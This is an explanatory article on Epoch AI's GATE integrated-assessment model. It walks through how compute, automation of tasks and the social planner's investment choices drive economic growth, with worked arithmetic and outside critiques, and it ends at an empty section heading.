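# Economic growth, compute and AI capability after full automation in Epoch AI's GATE model

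## What GATE is and how its parts work together

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is a computer simulation of how artificial intelligence might change the world economy. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that studies AI development, released it on 21 March 2025 with a technical paper and an interactive version in which anyone can change the assumptions. The simulation connects spending on AI, the share of human work that AI can do, and gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. It begins in 2025, with GWP at about $110 trillion. "Endogenous" means that the simulation calculates how much the world invests in AI and how fast chips and algorithms improve, which are inputs in simpler models.

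Ege Erdil started the project and built the first prototype. Andrei Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, refined the economics, and Tamay Besiroglu coordinated the work. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues wrote the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), for economists who know little about how developers build AI systems and for AI researchers who know little about growth theory. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe the dispute the model was meant to inform. Economists such as Daron Acemoglu expect AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years. Others think AI could bring explosive growth, meaning world output growing more than 30% a year, compared with a recent average of about 3%.

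An integrated assessment model combines models from separate fields so that the results of each feed into the others. The best-known examples come from climate economics. Economic activity produces emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming damages the economy, which in turn changes how much it emits. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) is a recent example. Epoch's GATE model has the same circular structure with AI in place of the climate, but its feedback mostly enlarges the economy.

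### One dollar round the loop

GATE has three modules, which cover AI development, automation and the wider economy. Following a dollar through them shows how they fit together.

In GATE, one more dollar spent on AI chips at the start of 2025 buys hardware that can perform about 10^18 floating-point operations (FLOP) a year. AI researchers measure computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Epoch bases its starting price on Nvidia's H100 chip. A dollar buys less if everyone is buying at once, because Epoch includes an adjustment cost, an extra cost of expanding the stock of chips quickly. About 30% of the hardware wears out or fails each year.

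The dollar could go to research instead. Research on chips raises the number of operations that later dollars will buy, but does nothing for chips already in place. Research on algorithms makes every operation more productive, including those on old chips. To put both kinds of progress on one scale, Epoch uses effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by a factor for better algorithms:

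C = Q × S

Here Q is the physical computation available in a year and S is the algorithm factor, which starts at 1. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed for a given result, S doubles, which in GATE has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. The product of Q and S is measured in effective FLOP, or eFLOP.

The case for this shortcut is largely empirical. Research on scaling laws has found that simple functions of computation predict the performance of AI systems remarkably well. Algorithms have also improved steadily enough to measure. Erdil and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halves every 8 to 16 months. But they acknowledge that a single number omits important details. Some steps in training must happen one after another, so extra chips can't speed them up, and Erdil's 2024 work with David Schneider-Joseph found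 that the time needed to move data could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. An algorithm that halves the computation needed in a small system might cut it by a factor of ten in a large one. Some improvements only reduce the computation needed for existing abilities, while others make new ones possible, and effective compute doesn't distinguish between the two. The model also leaves out training data. These omissions are serious because effective compute is the only thing in GATE that makes AI more capable.

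The computation a dollar buys can go to training or inference. In training, a computer adjusts the billions or trillions of numbers inside an AI system until the system performs well. Inference is running the trained system to do work. Training is a fixed cost because developers can copy a trained system as often as they like, whereas inference costs money each time the system is used. In GATE, training mainly widens the range of tasks that AI can do, and inference determines how much of each task it does.

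Inference can partly stand in for training. A chess program that searches for longer plays better, and a language model can produce many answers and keep the best. Under Epoch's default settings, using 100 times as much inference on a task makes up for having one-tenth of the training. Epoch limits this substitution to 100,000 times as much inference. Beyond that limit, only more training can make a hard task achievable.

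If the computation the dollar buys goes to training, it is added to a running total of training computation. Epoch treats all the world's training as one continuous run. This is untrue, but it introduces little error because training budgets have grown so fast that the newest additions are much larger than everything before them. The total starts at 5 × 10^25 eFLOP, so a year of the dollar's computation adds about one part in fifty million. As the total grows, so does the share of tasks that AI can perform. That share starts at roughly 10% and can rise to full automation, when AI can do every economically useful task, whether or not it yet does them all.

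Computation used for inference becomes digital workers. A digital worker is the amount of running AI that does as much of a task as one human worker. Epoch AI's documentation gives default requirements per digital worker of 10^15 eFLOP a year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest. Epoch AI loosely bases the first figure on early software for reading printed characters and derives the second from an estimate of the computation in a human brain. By these figures, a dollar of 2025 hardware could run a thousand digital workers on the easiest task, while one digital worker on the hardest task would need a million dollars of hardware, even after enough training to bring the running cost down to its minimum.

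Human and digital workers together supply effective labour, the combined input across all tasks. The tasks complement one another, so a surplus of digital workers in one cannot make up for a shortage of people in another, and the tasks AI cannot yet do limit how much the others contribute. Effective labour combines with ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, to produce output. Part of the extra output pays for more chips and research, and the cycle repeats.

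The loop can speed up growth because it lets investment increase the supply of labour. By default, the human workforce grows by 0.25% a year regardless of investment, while the digital workforce grows as fast as money, chips and algorithms allow. Epoch holds the general productivity of the economy constant, so AI raises output only by adding labour, not by inventing a better engine or a new material.

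### The social planner

In GATE, a single social planner makes the spending decisions that companies, governments and households make in the real world. A social planner is a standard device in economics, an imaginary decision-maker who controls all the world's resources and cares only about people's welfare. Every year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, compute hardware, hardware research and software research. It also divides the year's effective compute between training and inference.

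The planner's aim is to make the following sum as large as possible:

V = Σ e^(−(β − g)(t − 1)) × (c^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η)

The sum runs over years t, and c is consumption per person in each year. The fraction on the right is utility, the benefit that a typical household gets from its consumption. The term in front of it is a discount that gives later years less weight. Epoch sets the discount rate β at 5% a year and population growth g at 0.25%. Population growth offsets a little of the discount because more people will benefit in later years. With these values, a unit of utility ten years from now counts for about 62% as much as one today, and a unit eighty years from now counts for about 2% as much.

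The parameter η, set at 1.45, controls how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Once a household's consumption has doubled, another dollar does it only about 37% as much good as before. Both settings discourage investment, because investing takes consumption from people now, when they are relatively poor, and gives it to people later, when they are richer and extra consumption counts for less. If the planner still invests heavily in AI, it is because the later gain in consumption is enormous.

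Epoch chose a planner partly for convenience and partly to avoid guessing what the market for AI will look like. Erdil and colleagues think the planner's choices may be a reasonable guide if the important markets are competitive. They also note that the planner will tend to spend more on research than real firms would, because it counts the benefits to a company's rivals and the company does not. To account for this, an optional add-on weakens the incentive to do research. GATE also has no competing laboratories, wages, prices or interest rates. The lack of interest rates is a pity, since market rates reflect expectations about the future and would have given economists an early way to test the model.

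The planner also has perfect foresight. From the first year, it knows how much compute each further step of automation will take, how much every kind of research will yield, and that AI will eventually be able to do every task. The default run, which is GATE with Epoch's preset parameters and no add-ons, has no uncertainty. Unlike a real investor who put money into data centres in 2025, the planner therefore knows that what it is paying for will arrive.

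This shows in the default run, where the planner immediately devotes about 20% of world output to AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025). Epoch roughly estimates that the major AI firms spent $200 billion on computing in 2024. The launch post calls the 20% unrealistic and attributes it partly to another assumption, that software alone can replace human workers in every task, without robots. With a second add-on, the planner is unsure how much work AI will ever be able to automate, so it invests less.

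### Finding the planner's best plan

No formula gives the solution to the planner's problem, so Epoch searches for it using gradient descent, the method developers also use to train neural networks. The program starts with a guess at the whole plan, year by year. It simulates the economy under that plan, adds up the discounted utility, and calculates how a small change in each choice would alter the total. Then it adjusts each choice slightly in the direction that raises the total and runs the simulation again. It stops when further changes make almost no difference, or when it reaches a set number of rounds.

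The model runs in one-year steps. In each step, the planner sets five shares of output and two shares of compute. Each group must add up to 100%, so only five of the seven shares are free. Ordinary formulas determine the remaining details, such as how to divide digital workers among the tasks that AI can do.

Users normally see about 80 years of results, but the program solves for about 160, which means adjusting 800 separate numbers. The planner's objective is a sum over an endless future, which a computer has to cut off somewhere. A planner whose world ended in year 80 would stop investing shortly before then, because new factories and chips would have no time to pay off. Solving for twice as long pushes this behaviour past the years displayed. Erdil and colleagues tried even longer horizons and found that the results hardly changed.

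The search can miss the best solution. Gradient descent is like climbing a hill in fog by always stepping upwards. The climber may stop too early or end up on a minor summit with a higher one nearby. It is unclear how well Epoch AI guards against these failures. The paper's appendix still contains a drafting note suggesting that someone describe any safeguards against stopping on a minor summit, but no description follows. Epoch AI does tell users that some parameter settings produce unreliable results, and it suggests checking by changing a parameter very slightly and running the model again. If the outcome changes a great deal, the search is probably at fault, and the strange kink in the graph probably has no economic meaning.

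### How to read the results

Epoch AI presents GATE's results as conditional, not as its own forecast. They show what would happen if the equations and chosen parameter values were right, and if computation and better algorithms were the only drivers of AI progress. Epoch AI recommends the model for studying broad patterns, such as whether heavy investment comes before or after the payoff, and considers the specific numbers much less reliable. It also says GATE will probably predict poorly near and after full automation, because the model is mainly meant to describe the approach to that point.

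The people who built the model partly follow this advice themselves. Potlogea and Ho consider the default run's growth rate of 23% in 2027 extremely unlikely to prove correct, but they argue that the simulations should lead economists to take explosive growth more seriously. This position is defensible but slightly awkward, because the difference between faster growth and explosive growth is itself a matter of numbers. A reader who accepts the pattern therefore has to trust the quantities to some extent.

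In Epoch's experience using the model, GATE's results depend most on assumptions about the amount of training needed for full automation, how far below that amount automation begins to spread, and the returns to hardware and software research. In late November 2026, Epoch's documentation still described a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the parameters systematically and record the effect on the results, as planned work.

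In the launch post, Epoch had also promised a second technical paper on the model's predictions "in the near future". That paper does not seem to have appeared either. The closest thing to it is Potlogea and Ho's June 2025 commentary in the newsletter *Gradient Updates*, where posts carry their authors' views and not necessarily Epoch's. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) described fitting the model to real-world data as further work and mentioned no new version among its plans for the year. None of the ten newest publications on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, the most recent dated 3 December 2026, is about GATE. As far as Epoch's public record shows, the March 2025 version is still current, and its defaults have aged. For instance, the largest training run at the start of the simulation is still Google's Gemini Ultra.

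## Full automation, and growth on the way to it

Epoch represents all economically useful tasks as a line from 0 to 1, with the easiest task for AI at 0 and the hardest at 1. The share of tasks that AI can do, f, is how far along the line AI has got. f starts at about 10%, and full automation is when it reaches 100%.

The line includes both physical and cognitive tasks, but Epoch AI takes no view on where particular tasks fall. It assumes only that tasks further along need more computation, both to train an AI system and to run it, and that their order is fixed. More investment can therefore make AI capable of tasks sooner, but not in a different order. The line also never gets longer, because GATE doesn't include the creation of new kinds of work.

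The model doesn't treat robots separately, so a digital worker needs only computation to do a roofer's job. Machines are counted only in the general capital stock, which isn't divided among tasks. In the technical paper, *GATE*, Epoch concedes that the difference between manual and cognitive work probably matters a lot, because AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world. It left the difference out partly because economists lack good measurements of what physical tasks are worth and what robotic labour would cost. The model can therefore reach full automation in a year when the world has far too few robots to make use of it.

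### From training to automation

Epoch calculates f in two steps. It first adjusts the running total of training computation, C_T, for what AI systems can gain from extra inference:

C* = C_T × ι^(1/m)

Here ι is the largest factor by which developers can usefully increase inference, and m is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of inference that replace one order of magnitude of training. The defaults are 10^5 for ι and 2 for m, so the adjustment multiplies training by 10^2.5, or about 316. Epoch based ι on a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, who found that developers could increase inference by two to six orders of magnitude, depending on the task. Epoch chose four, then added one because developers often train a system for longer than necessary to make it cheaper to run, and they could instead train it less and use more inference.

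The automation function then converts C* into a share of tasks:

- f = 0.1 if C* is below C_low
- f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C* − log C_low) / (log C_full − log C_low) if C* is between C_low and C_full
- f = 1 if C* is above C_full

C_full is the training needed for full automation without extra inference. Its default is 10^36.5 eFLOP, which Epoch took from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimates of the computation needed to train transformative AI. Cotra based them on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. C_low is the point at which AI starts to take on new tasks. Epoch sets it through the FLOP gap fraction, adapted from Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff. The fraction is the distance from C_low to C_full, in orders of magnitude, divided by the distance from the first training run to C_full. If it were near zero, AI would automate nothing new until it could automate everything, while at 100%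 automation would advance steadily from the first training run. The default is 55%.

Some arithmetic shows what these settings imply. The first training run is 5 × 10^25 eFLOP, so C_full lies 10.8 orders of magnitude above it. The gap is 55% of that, or 5.9 orders of magnitude, which puts C_low at about 10^30.6. Over the gap f climbs from 10% to 100%, so each tenfold increase in training lets AI do about another 15% of all tasks. (Epoch's formula for the gap measures from 20% automation, which would make the figure about 13%, but the automation function itself starts from 10%.)

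Inference scaling brings both points closer by making the first training run count as about 10^28.2. Training still has to grow about 230-fold before AI can do a single new task. Full automation comes when the training total reaches 10^34, 200 million times the actual size of the first run.

The defaults behind these figures are only loosely justified. Epoch set the gap fraction at 55% partly because a decade of growth at recent rates would take training compute to about 10^30.5, and other researchers had suggested that AI could automate a substantial amount of work within a decade. But that reasoning leaves out inference scaling, which brings the same trend to C_low in under five years, so automation comes sooner in the model than the argument for the 55% implies. If the gap fraction were 80%, the top of Epoch's range, AI would be taking on new tasks from the first day.

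The training requirement is even less certain, and Epoch allows a range of 10^33 to 10^41. At the bottom of that range, AI would start automating new tasks after a sixfold increase in training, and each further tenfold increase would automate another 22% of all tasks. At the top, training would have to grow about 24,000-fold first, and each further tenfold increase would automate another 11%.

The starting figure of 10% is also rough. Epoch needed a number above zero, because computation for inference would be worthless if AI could do no tasks. It noted that computing's share of world output had risen to about 0.1% by the 2000s, and calculated that this would correspond to 10% of tasks in GATE. It also cited the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that the task content of production changed by about 10% between 1987 and 2017. Neither figure directly measures the share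 of tasks AI could do in 2025.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the model for Epoch, asked whether including inference makes a difference. Inference scaling brings full automation closer by 2.5 orders of magnitude of compute. But Epoch's range for the training requirement spans eight orders of magnitude, and a user could produce much the same path for f by ignoring inference scaling and choosing a lower requirement. Inference scaling has a more distinctive effect on the cost of tasks that AI has just become able to do.

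### What AI can do and what it does

Even at full automation, the planner can go on using people wherever they are the better choice. This depends on the computation needed to run one digital worker for a year:

R_i = max(1, C_i / C_T)^m × 10^(15 + 9i)

Here i is the task's position on the line, and C_i is the training the task requires without extra inference. The first factor is a penalty for insufficient training, and the second is the minimum compute needed to run the task.

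By this formula, AI can do about 62% of tasks with the minimum computation when full automation arrives. The other 38% carry a penalty that multiplies the computation they need, by up to 10^5 for the hardest task. That task's minimum is 10^24 eFLOP a year, so one digital worker would need 10^29 eFLOP a year, ten times all the computation available for running AI at the start of the simulation. At 2025 prices the hardware would cost about $100 billion. Chips and algorithms will be much better by the time training reaches 10^34 eFLOP, but people may still be cheaper for the hardest work. Further training reduces the penalty, which disappears once the total reaches 10^36.5 eFLOP.

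Ben Golub, an economist at Northwestern University, questioned this part of the model in a review that Epoch AI published. In GATE, more training makes hard tasks cheaper to run, yet AI companies usually charge the most per unit of text for their largest models. Golub suggested that a larger model might still be cheaper per task because it solves problems more directly, and he asked for an explicit argument. The technical paper explains the idea in words and relies on Villalobos and Atkinson for the size of the effect.

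In GATE, once AI can do a task, only the cost of computing limits its use. The planner deploys digital workers as soon as they are cheap enough, whereas real companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology. Potlogea and Ho report that sceptics have criticised the model for leaving out this slow diffusion. GATE also has no laws reserving jobs for people, though Epoch says a later version might include restrictions on automating lawyers and judges.

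### Why the remaining tasks hold back the rest

Until AI can do everything, growth depends heavily on the tasks it can't do. Economists speak of Baumol effects, after the economist William Baumol. When some activities become far more productive and others don't, the slow ones increasingly limit total output and become more valuable. In GATE these effects come from the formula for effective labour, a standard one known as constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

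E = (∫ E_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

E_i is the number of human and digital workers on task i, and the integral adds up the contributions from all tasks. The parameter ρ controls how well extra labour on one task makes up for a shortage on another. If ρ were 1, workers on different tasks would be perfect substitutes. If it were far below zero, effective labour would be little more than the amount of labour on the scarcest task. Epoch's default is −0.65.

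A large number raised to a negative power is close to zero. So when a task has a vast supply of digital workers, its term almost vanishes from the integral, and the scarcer tasks determine the total. This makes it possible to calculate a ceiling on effective labour. Suppose digital workers are unlimited on every task that AI can do, and all L human workers move to the remaining tasks and spread out evenly. Each of those tasks then has L / (1 − f) workers, and the formula becomes:

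E = L × (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1) = L × (1 − f)^(−2.54)

If workers can't move between tasks, each remaining task keeps only the people it started with, and the exponent is 1/ρ, or −1.54. This version of the formula matches an example from Epoch in which ρ is −0.5, nobody moves, and unlimited labour on a third of the tasks multiplies the total by 2.25, which is (2/3)^(−2).

The table gives the ceilings for the default ρ, as multiples of effective labour without AI, and the training total at which AI can first do each share of tasks. The figures come from the equations, not from Epoch's simulation.

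| Share of tasks AI can do | Training total (eFLOP) | Ceiling if workers move freely | Ceiling if workers can't move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | starting level | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 10^29.4 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 10^30.7 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 10^32.0 | 21 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 10^33.3 | 345 | 35 |
| 99% | 10^33.9 | 119,000 | 1,200 |

The bottleneck is severe at first. The computation available at the start could run more than a trillion digital workers on the tasks that AI can already do, hundreds of times the human workforce of 3.6 billion, but they could raise effective labour by no more than about 30%. The bottleneck weakens greatly near full automation, partly because many people are then working on the few tasks that remain. At 100% automation, effective labour has no such limit because digital workers can be added to every task.

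The ceiling also explains why it matters that AI eventually masters every task. Users can set GATE so that AI never manages the last 20%. Epoch AI reports that the results are generally similar until AI reaches that limit, as long as the share it can manage is large enough. But effective labour could then never exceed about 59 times its level without AI, and growth would eventually fall to 0.25% a year, the growth rate of the human workforce, because GATE has no other lasting source of growth.

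All of this is sensitive to ρ. Epoch allows values from −5 to −0.2. With AI able to do half of all tasks and workers free to move, the ceiling is 2.3 at one end of that range and 64 at the other. The evidence for the default is indirect. Epoch took a 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues, which put the economy's long-run elasticity of substitution between 0.45 and 0.87, converted both ends into values of ρ and averaged them. (The average is closer to −0.69 than −0.65, which makes little difference.)

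A bigger problem is that Knoblach and colleagues studied how easily the US economy replaces labour with capital, whereas GATE needs an estimate of how easily one task makes up for another. The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who use a similar formula to study past automation, explain in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that the two quantities differ once businesses can respond to wages and prices by automating more tasks.

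### Growth before full automation

Despite these bottlenecks, growth in GATE accelerates early. In the launch post, *GATE*, Epoch reported growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average during automation, or roughly 6% to 60% a year, over about a decade. In June 2025, Potlogea and Ho published a plot of growth against the share of tasks automated, using the default settings. In that plot, world output can grow by more than 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Explosive growth, above 30% a year, requires automating about 50% to 70% of tasks.

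Potlogea and Ho had expected the model to produce explosive growth, but not such large effects so long before full automation. They concluded that Baumol effects are weaker than they had thought. Growth usually still accelerated when the tasks were made much more complementary.

It may seem strange that an economy could grow by 20% a year while people still do most of the tasks. The ceiling on effective labour helps to explain it. Output in GATE is proportional to effective labour to the power 0.65 and capital to the power 0.35. If digital workers are unlimited on the tasks AI can do, people move freely and the capital stock stays fixed, output is proportional to (1 − f)^(−1.65). Its growth rate is then:

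growth = 1.65 × (yearly rise in f) / (1 − f)

If training grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the trend Epoch used when it chose the FLOP gap, AI becomes able to do another 7.6% of all tasks each year. By this formula, output grows by 18% a year when f is 30%, and growth passes 30% a year when f is a little under 60%. These figures are close to Epoch's. Some of the match must be luck, because in the simulation capital grows, digital workers are scarce on the newest tasks and the planner sets the pace of training. But the calculation shows how rapid growth and strong bottlenecks can coexist. The tasks AI can't do limit how much it can add to output at any moment, but that limit keeps rising if AI keeps mastering new tasks quickly.

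At the historical pace of automation, a change of 10% over thirty years or about a third of a percentage point a year, the same formula implies that automation would add only about 0.6% to annual growth when f is 10%. Baumol effects are therefore weak in GATE in large part because the model assumes fast automation.

Economists who expect slower automation draw the opposite conclusion from similar bottlenecks. When Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which AI continues the historical pattern of US automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that faster growth requires AI to take over the vast majority of these bottlenecks, or "weak links", which delays the large gains. The disagreement is partly about ρ, but at least as much about whether AI can automate several percent of all human tasks every year. GATE can't settle the disagreement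 because it assumes more training will make this pace possible.

### Making the model less aggressive

To see whether missing frictions were responsible for such implausibly fast growth, Potlogea and Ho turned on GATE's three optional add-ons together.

The research wedge weakens the incentive to do research by making the planner act as if research spending were smaller by a chosen factor, which is 8 by default and was 10 in Potlogea and Ho's test. Progress in GATE is proportional to research spending to the power 0.14, so dividing the spending by 10 lowers the apparent rate of progress by only about 28%. Epoch AI's descriptions of the wedge conflict. In the paper's appendix, the planner underestimates the value of research, but research still yields its true returns. In the documentation, Epoch AI says the wedge reduces the true returns too, and calls it quite conservative for that reason.

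Under investor uncertainty, the planner considers several possible automation functions. They all follow the same path at first, but some level off before full automation. The planner assigns a probability to each and discards any that AI's progress has disproved. Potlogea and Ho gave a 50% chance to automation stopping at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance to full automation being possible. In the simulation the optimistic function is always the correct one, so the planner's doubts disappear as soon as AI gets past 30%. The test therefore covers investors who hesitate early on, but not those who remain doubtful when AI can do 60% or 80% of tasks, which is when growth becomes explosive.

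The remaining add-on makes the deliberately extreme assumption that each worker can do only one task and can't learn another, even if AI takes over their task completely. When AI can do 40% of tasks, the add-on lowers the ceiling on effective labour from 3.7 to 2.2 times the level without AI.

With all three add-ons active, world output still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, comparable to the fastest growth of twentieth-century East Asian economies. Growth is still explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho see this as evidence that their finding is robust to many of the sceptics' objections.

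The figure at 40% is the more informative of the two, because it suggests that GATE can produce very fast growth even when people can't move to the work where they're needed. The explosive growth around full automation is less surprising, because none of the add-ons, at these settings, permanently prevents AI from doing any task. They can only delay the surge and make it gentler. If workers can't move and capital is fixed, Epoch's defaults happen to make the ceiling on output proportional to 1 / (1 − f), which still rises without limit as f approaches 100%.

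Potlogea and Ho accept that no single model can include every bottleneck, and they worry that adding more and more would amount to forcing the model to produce a desired result. The worry is reasonable, but leaving bottlenecks out also affects the result.

### Changing relationships and new tasks

Golub's main criticism was that Epoch keeps ρ constant throughout the simulation. He argued that the relationship between people and AI will change as AI improves. An AI system might at first do routine work that makes an experienced employee more valuable, and later replace that employee or become their supervisor.

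Golub pointed to *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025), which models organisations where less knowledgeable people do routine work and more knowledgeable people deal with the exceptions. In the model, AI that can work on its own mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that can only assist mainly benefits the least knowledgeable. Whether AI helps a particular person therefore depends on what it can do and on that person's role in the organisation, and one constant can't represent all of that.

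GATE captures a simple version of the change. People on a task that AI can't do become more valuable as the number of digital workers on other tasks grows, and they lose that advantage once AI can do their task. But Golub thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might be fragile if ρ changed over time or varied across the economy. Such variation matters most before full automation, when the ceiling on effective labour depends strongly on ρ. Once AI can do every task, the planner can expand all of them together, and doubling the workers on every task doubles effective labour whatever the value of ρ.

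In the technical paper, Epoch largely agrees with Golub. It calls its own treatment quite simplified, expects the real relationships to be richer and to evolve, and cites Ide and Talamàs. A footnote suggests that modeling AI as a gradually better substitute for people within each task would produce similar predictions. This may be true, but Epoch gives no simulation to support it. Golub didn't recommend adding a changing ρ to this version of GATE.

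Another objection is that new tasks for people might keep appearing indefinitely. Past automation eliminated some kinds of work, but people found others to do, and some commentators expect new human tasks to permanently prevent full automation. Golub gave the example of people taking part in medical trials of drugs developed by AI. He asked Epoch to discuss more fully how ignoring new tasks affects the most important predictions. Epoch gave mainly practical reasons for leaving new tasks to a future release. They would make the model harder to compute, and GATE has relatively little to do with labour markets.

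Jones and Tonetti defend a fixed list of tasks better. When tasks are complements, a new task can reduce output because it adds another link that might be weak. They therefore treat most innovations as new procedures for old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. Similarly, typing figures into a spreadsheet is a new way to keep accounts.

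This defence works less well for tasks that require a human, such as testing whether a drug is safe for people. If such tasks always made up 10% of the total, effective labour could still rise to 345 times its level without AI, or 35 times if workers couldn't move between tasks, which would allow a long period of explosive growth. But the world would never reach full automation as Epoch defines it, and its growth would eventually fall to the growth rate of the human workforce.

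## Output growth once every task can be automated

If people are no longer essential to any task, the size of the human workforce no longer limits growth. Explosive growth in GATE can then continue as long as computation can replace human labour on every task, investment can increase both computation and ordinary capital, doubling every input doubles output, and the planner reinvests enough output to keep the inputs growing.

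### From inputs to output

The production function is the formula that turns inputs into output:

Y = A × E^(1 − α − μ) × K^α × F^μ

Y is GWP, E is effective labour (Epoch's own symbol is T) and K is ordinary capital. F is a fixed factor such as land or natural resources, which investment can't increase. A is general productivity, or how much the economy gets out of given inputs. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. The default for α is 0.35, so 1% more capital raises output by about 0.35%. The default for μ is zero, which removes the fixed factor. Epoch chooses A to make output $110 trillion at the start, then never changes it. That leaves:

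Y = A × E^0.65 × K^0.35

While effective labour is fixed, investment has diminishing returns. Doubling the capital stock raises output by only 27%, but it doubles the cost of replacing worn-out machines. After full automation, the planner can also double the number of digital workers on every task by doubling the stock of chips. With twice the capital and twice the labour, output doubles too, because 2^0.35 × 2^0.65 = 2.

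Suppose the planner keeps chips and ordinary capital in a fixed proportion, and call their combined value W. Output is then a constant multiple of W, and the growth rate follows directly:

Y = a × W

growth = s × a − d

Here, s is the share of output invested and d is the share of W that wears out each year. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the size of the economy, so output grows exponentially at a steady rate. Economists call this AK growth because they usually write the first formula as Y = AK.

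The technical paper, *GATE*, describes a gradual convergence to this kind of growth as labour becomes something the world can accumulate. According to Potlogea and Ho, the main lesson of the literature on explosive growth is that a range of standard models produce it because AI labour is much easier to accumulate than human labour. Some of those models also have increasing returns, where doubling the inputs more than doubles output, but Potlogea and Ho note that constant returns can be enough if the digital workforce grows quickly.

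### A worked example

AK growth is steady but not necessarily fast. The rate depends on how much an extra unit of effective labour costs. Epoch's default parameters allow a rough calculation. The figures below come from simple arithmetic, not the simulation, and assume that AI does every task with the minimum computation, that chips and algorithms stay at their 2025 level, and that there are no adjustment costs.

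One unit of effective labour is what one human worker contributes when people do everything and spread out evenly across tasks. To supply it with AI, the planner would use far fewer digital workers on the tasks that need the most computation. With ρ at −0.65, it would run one digital worker on the hardest task for every 285,000 on the easiest. The cheapest mix needs this much computation:

P = (∫ R_i^(ρ/(ρ − 1)) di)^((ρ − 1)/ρ) ≈ 4.8 × 10^21 eFLOP a year

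R_i is the minimum computation that one digital worker needs on task i. At the model's 2025 price of one dollar for hardware that performs 10^18 FLOP a year, the chips for one digital worker would cost about $4,840. Output per human worker at the start of the simulation is about $30,600 a year, so a digital worker that produced as much would cover the cost of its chips within months.

The planner invests in chips and machines until both earn the same return after depreciation, r. A standard formula then gives the growth of consumption per person:

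growth = (r − β) / η

As before, the discount rate β is 5% and η is 1.45. Population growth adds another 0.25%. The result depends on whether initial effective labour includes the digital workers running in 2025, because this affects the value of A.

| | People only | People and digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Effective labour at the start | 3.6 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Yearly output per dollar of chips and capital | $1.05 | $0.88 |
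| Return after depreciation | 85% | 68% |
| Growth in logs | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Growth per year | 74% | 55% |

A growth rate of 0.5 in logs multiplies output by e^0.5, or about 1.65, each year. In this example, the world economy doubles every 15 to 19 months. At the start of the simulation, the economy produces only 24 cents of output a year per dollar of ordinary capital, because there are too few workers to use that capital more productively.

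Adjustment costs (the costs of expanding quickly) would reduce these growth rates, while better chips and algorithms would raise them. If effective compute became ten times cheaper, output would grow 13-fold to 22-fold every year under the same formulas. That figure is not credible, but it shows how much GATE's behaviour must depend on adjustment costs.

AK growth also doesn't begin as soon as every task can be automated, because the hardest tasks still need extra inference. Producing a unit of effective labour entirely with digital workers would then take about 5 × 10^25 eFLOP a year, ten thousand times the figure in the example. People would probably keep doing the hardest tasks for a while, and the number of people would limit growth until digital workers became cheap enough to replace them.

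### Why bottlenecks still affect the growth rate

Once AI can do every task, Baumol effects no longer put a ceiling on effective labour. But ρ, the parameter behind them, still affects what effective labour costs. If tasks complement one another strongly, the planner can't economise much on the expensive ones. Repeating the calculation across Epoch's range for ρ gives very different results:

| ρ | Chips per unit of effective labour | Growth per year |
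|---|---|---|
| −5 | $33,000 | 3–5% |
| −0.65 (default) | $4,840 | 55–74% |
| −0.2 | $490 | 7-fold to 22-fold |

With chips and algorithms frozen at their 2025 level, a fully automated economy could grow at about the world economy's usual rate. Cheaper computation would raise that rate, and GATE's planner spends heavily on making computation cheaper. Full automation and constant returns lead to explosive growth only if digital workers are also cheap compared with what they produce.

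The same reasoning applies to robots, which GATE doesn't model separately. If robots raised the cost of effective labour from $4,840 to about $48,000 and wore out as fast as chips, the return on investment in the example would be no higher than the planner's 5% discount rate, so the planner would have no reason to keep expanding. Real robots might last longer than chips and get cheaper as production grew, so the example is only a rough guide to how much leaving them out could matter.

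### How much the planner must reinvest

The planner in the example invests about 72% of output to achieve growth of 55% to 74% a year. Global gross savings are only about 27% of world output, according to Epoch AI's documentation, which uses the figure to estimate the initial capital stock. If the planner invested 27% and divided it between chips and machines as well as possible, output would grow by only 5% to 10% a year. Explosive growth would require investing 44% to 52% of output.

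The planner's willingness to invest depends partly on η, for which Epoch allows values up to 6. When η is 6, the planner cares much less about making rich future people even richer, and growth in the example falls to 11–15% a year.

A return of 68% or more would give real investors a strong incentive to save, and an economy growing this fast could increase its consumption every year while investing most of its output. But GATE doesn't show that households and firms would invest that much, because the model's planner chooses investment without accounting for taxes, expropriation or who owns the chips.

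### What Epoch has published about later years

Epoch's written accounts of GATE don't give the default run's growth rate after full automation. The launch post, *GATE*, gives a range of 2 to 20 times the historical average, but only for the period of automation. Potlogea and Ho's graph plots growth against the share of tasks automated, so it can't show how growth changes after that share reaches 100%.

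Users can look at later years in the interactive version, but Epoch AI expects the model to predict those years poorly. Of the two outside reviewers, Greenblatt suggested describing some concrete findings in the paper for readers interested in AI forecasting, and Golub asked for more scenarios with graphs in the main text. A long default run with a discussion of why growth settles where it does would have been especially useful, because the equations determine the form of growth much more clearly than its speed.

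### Why growth levels off

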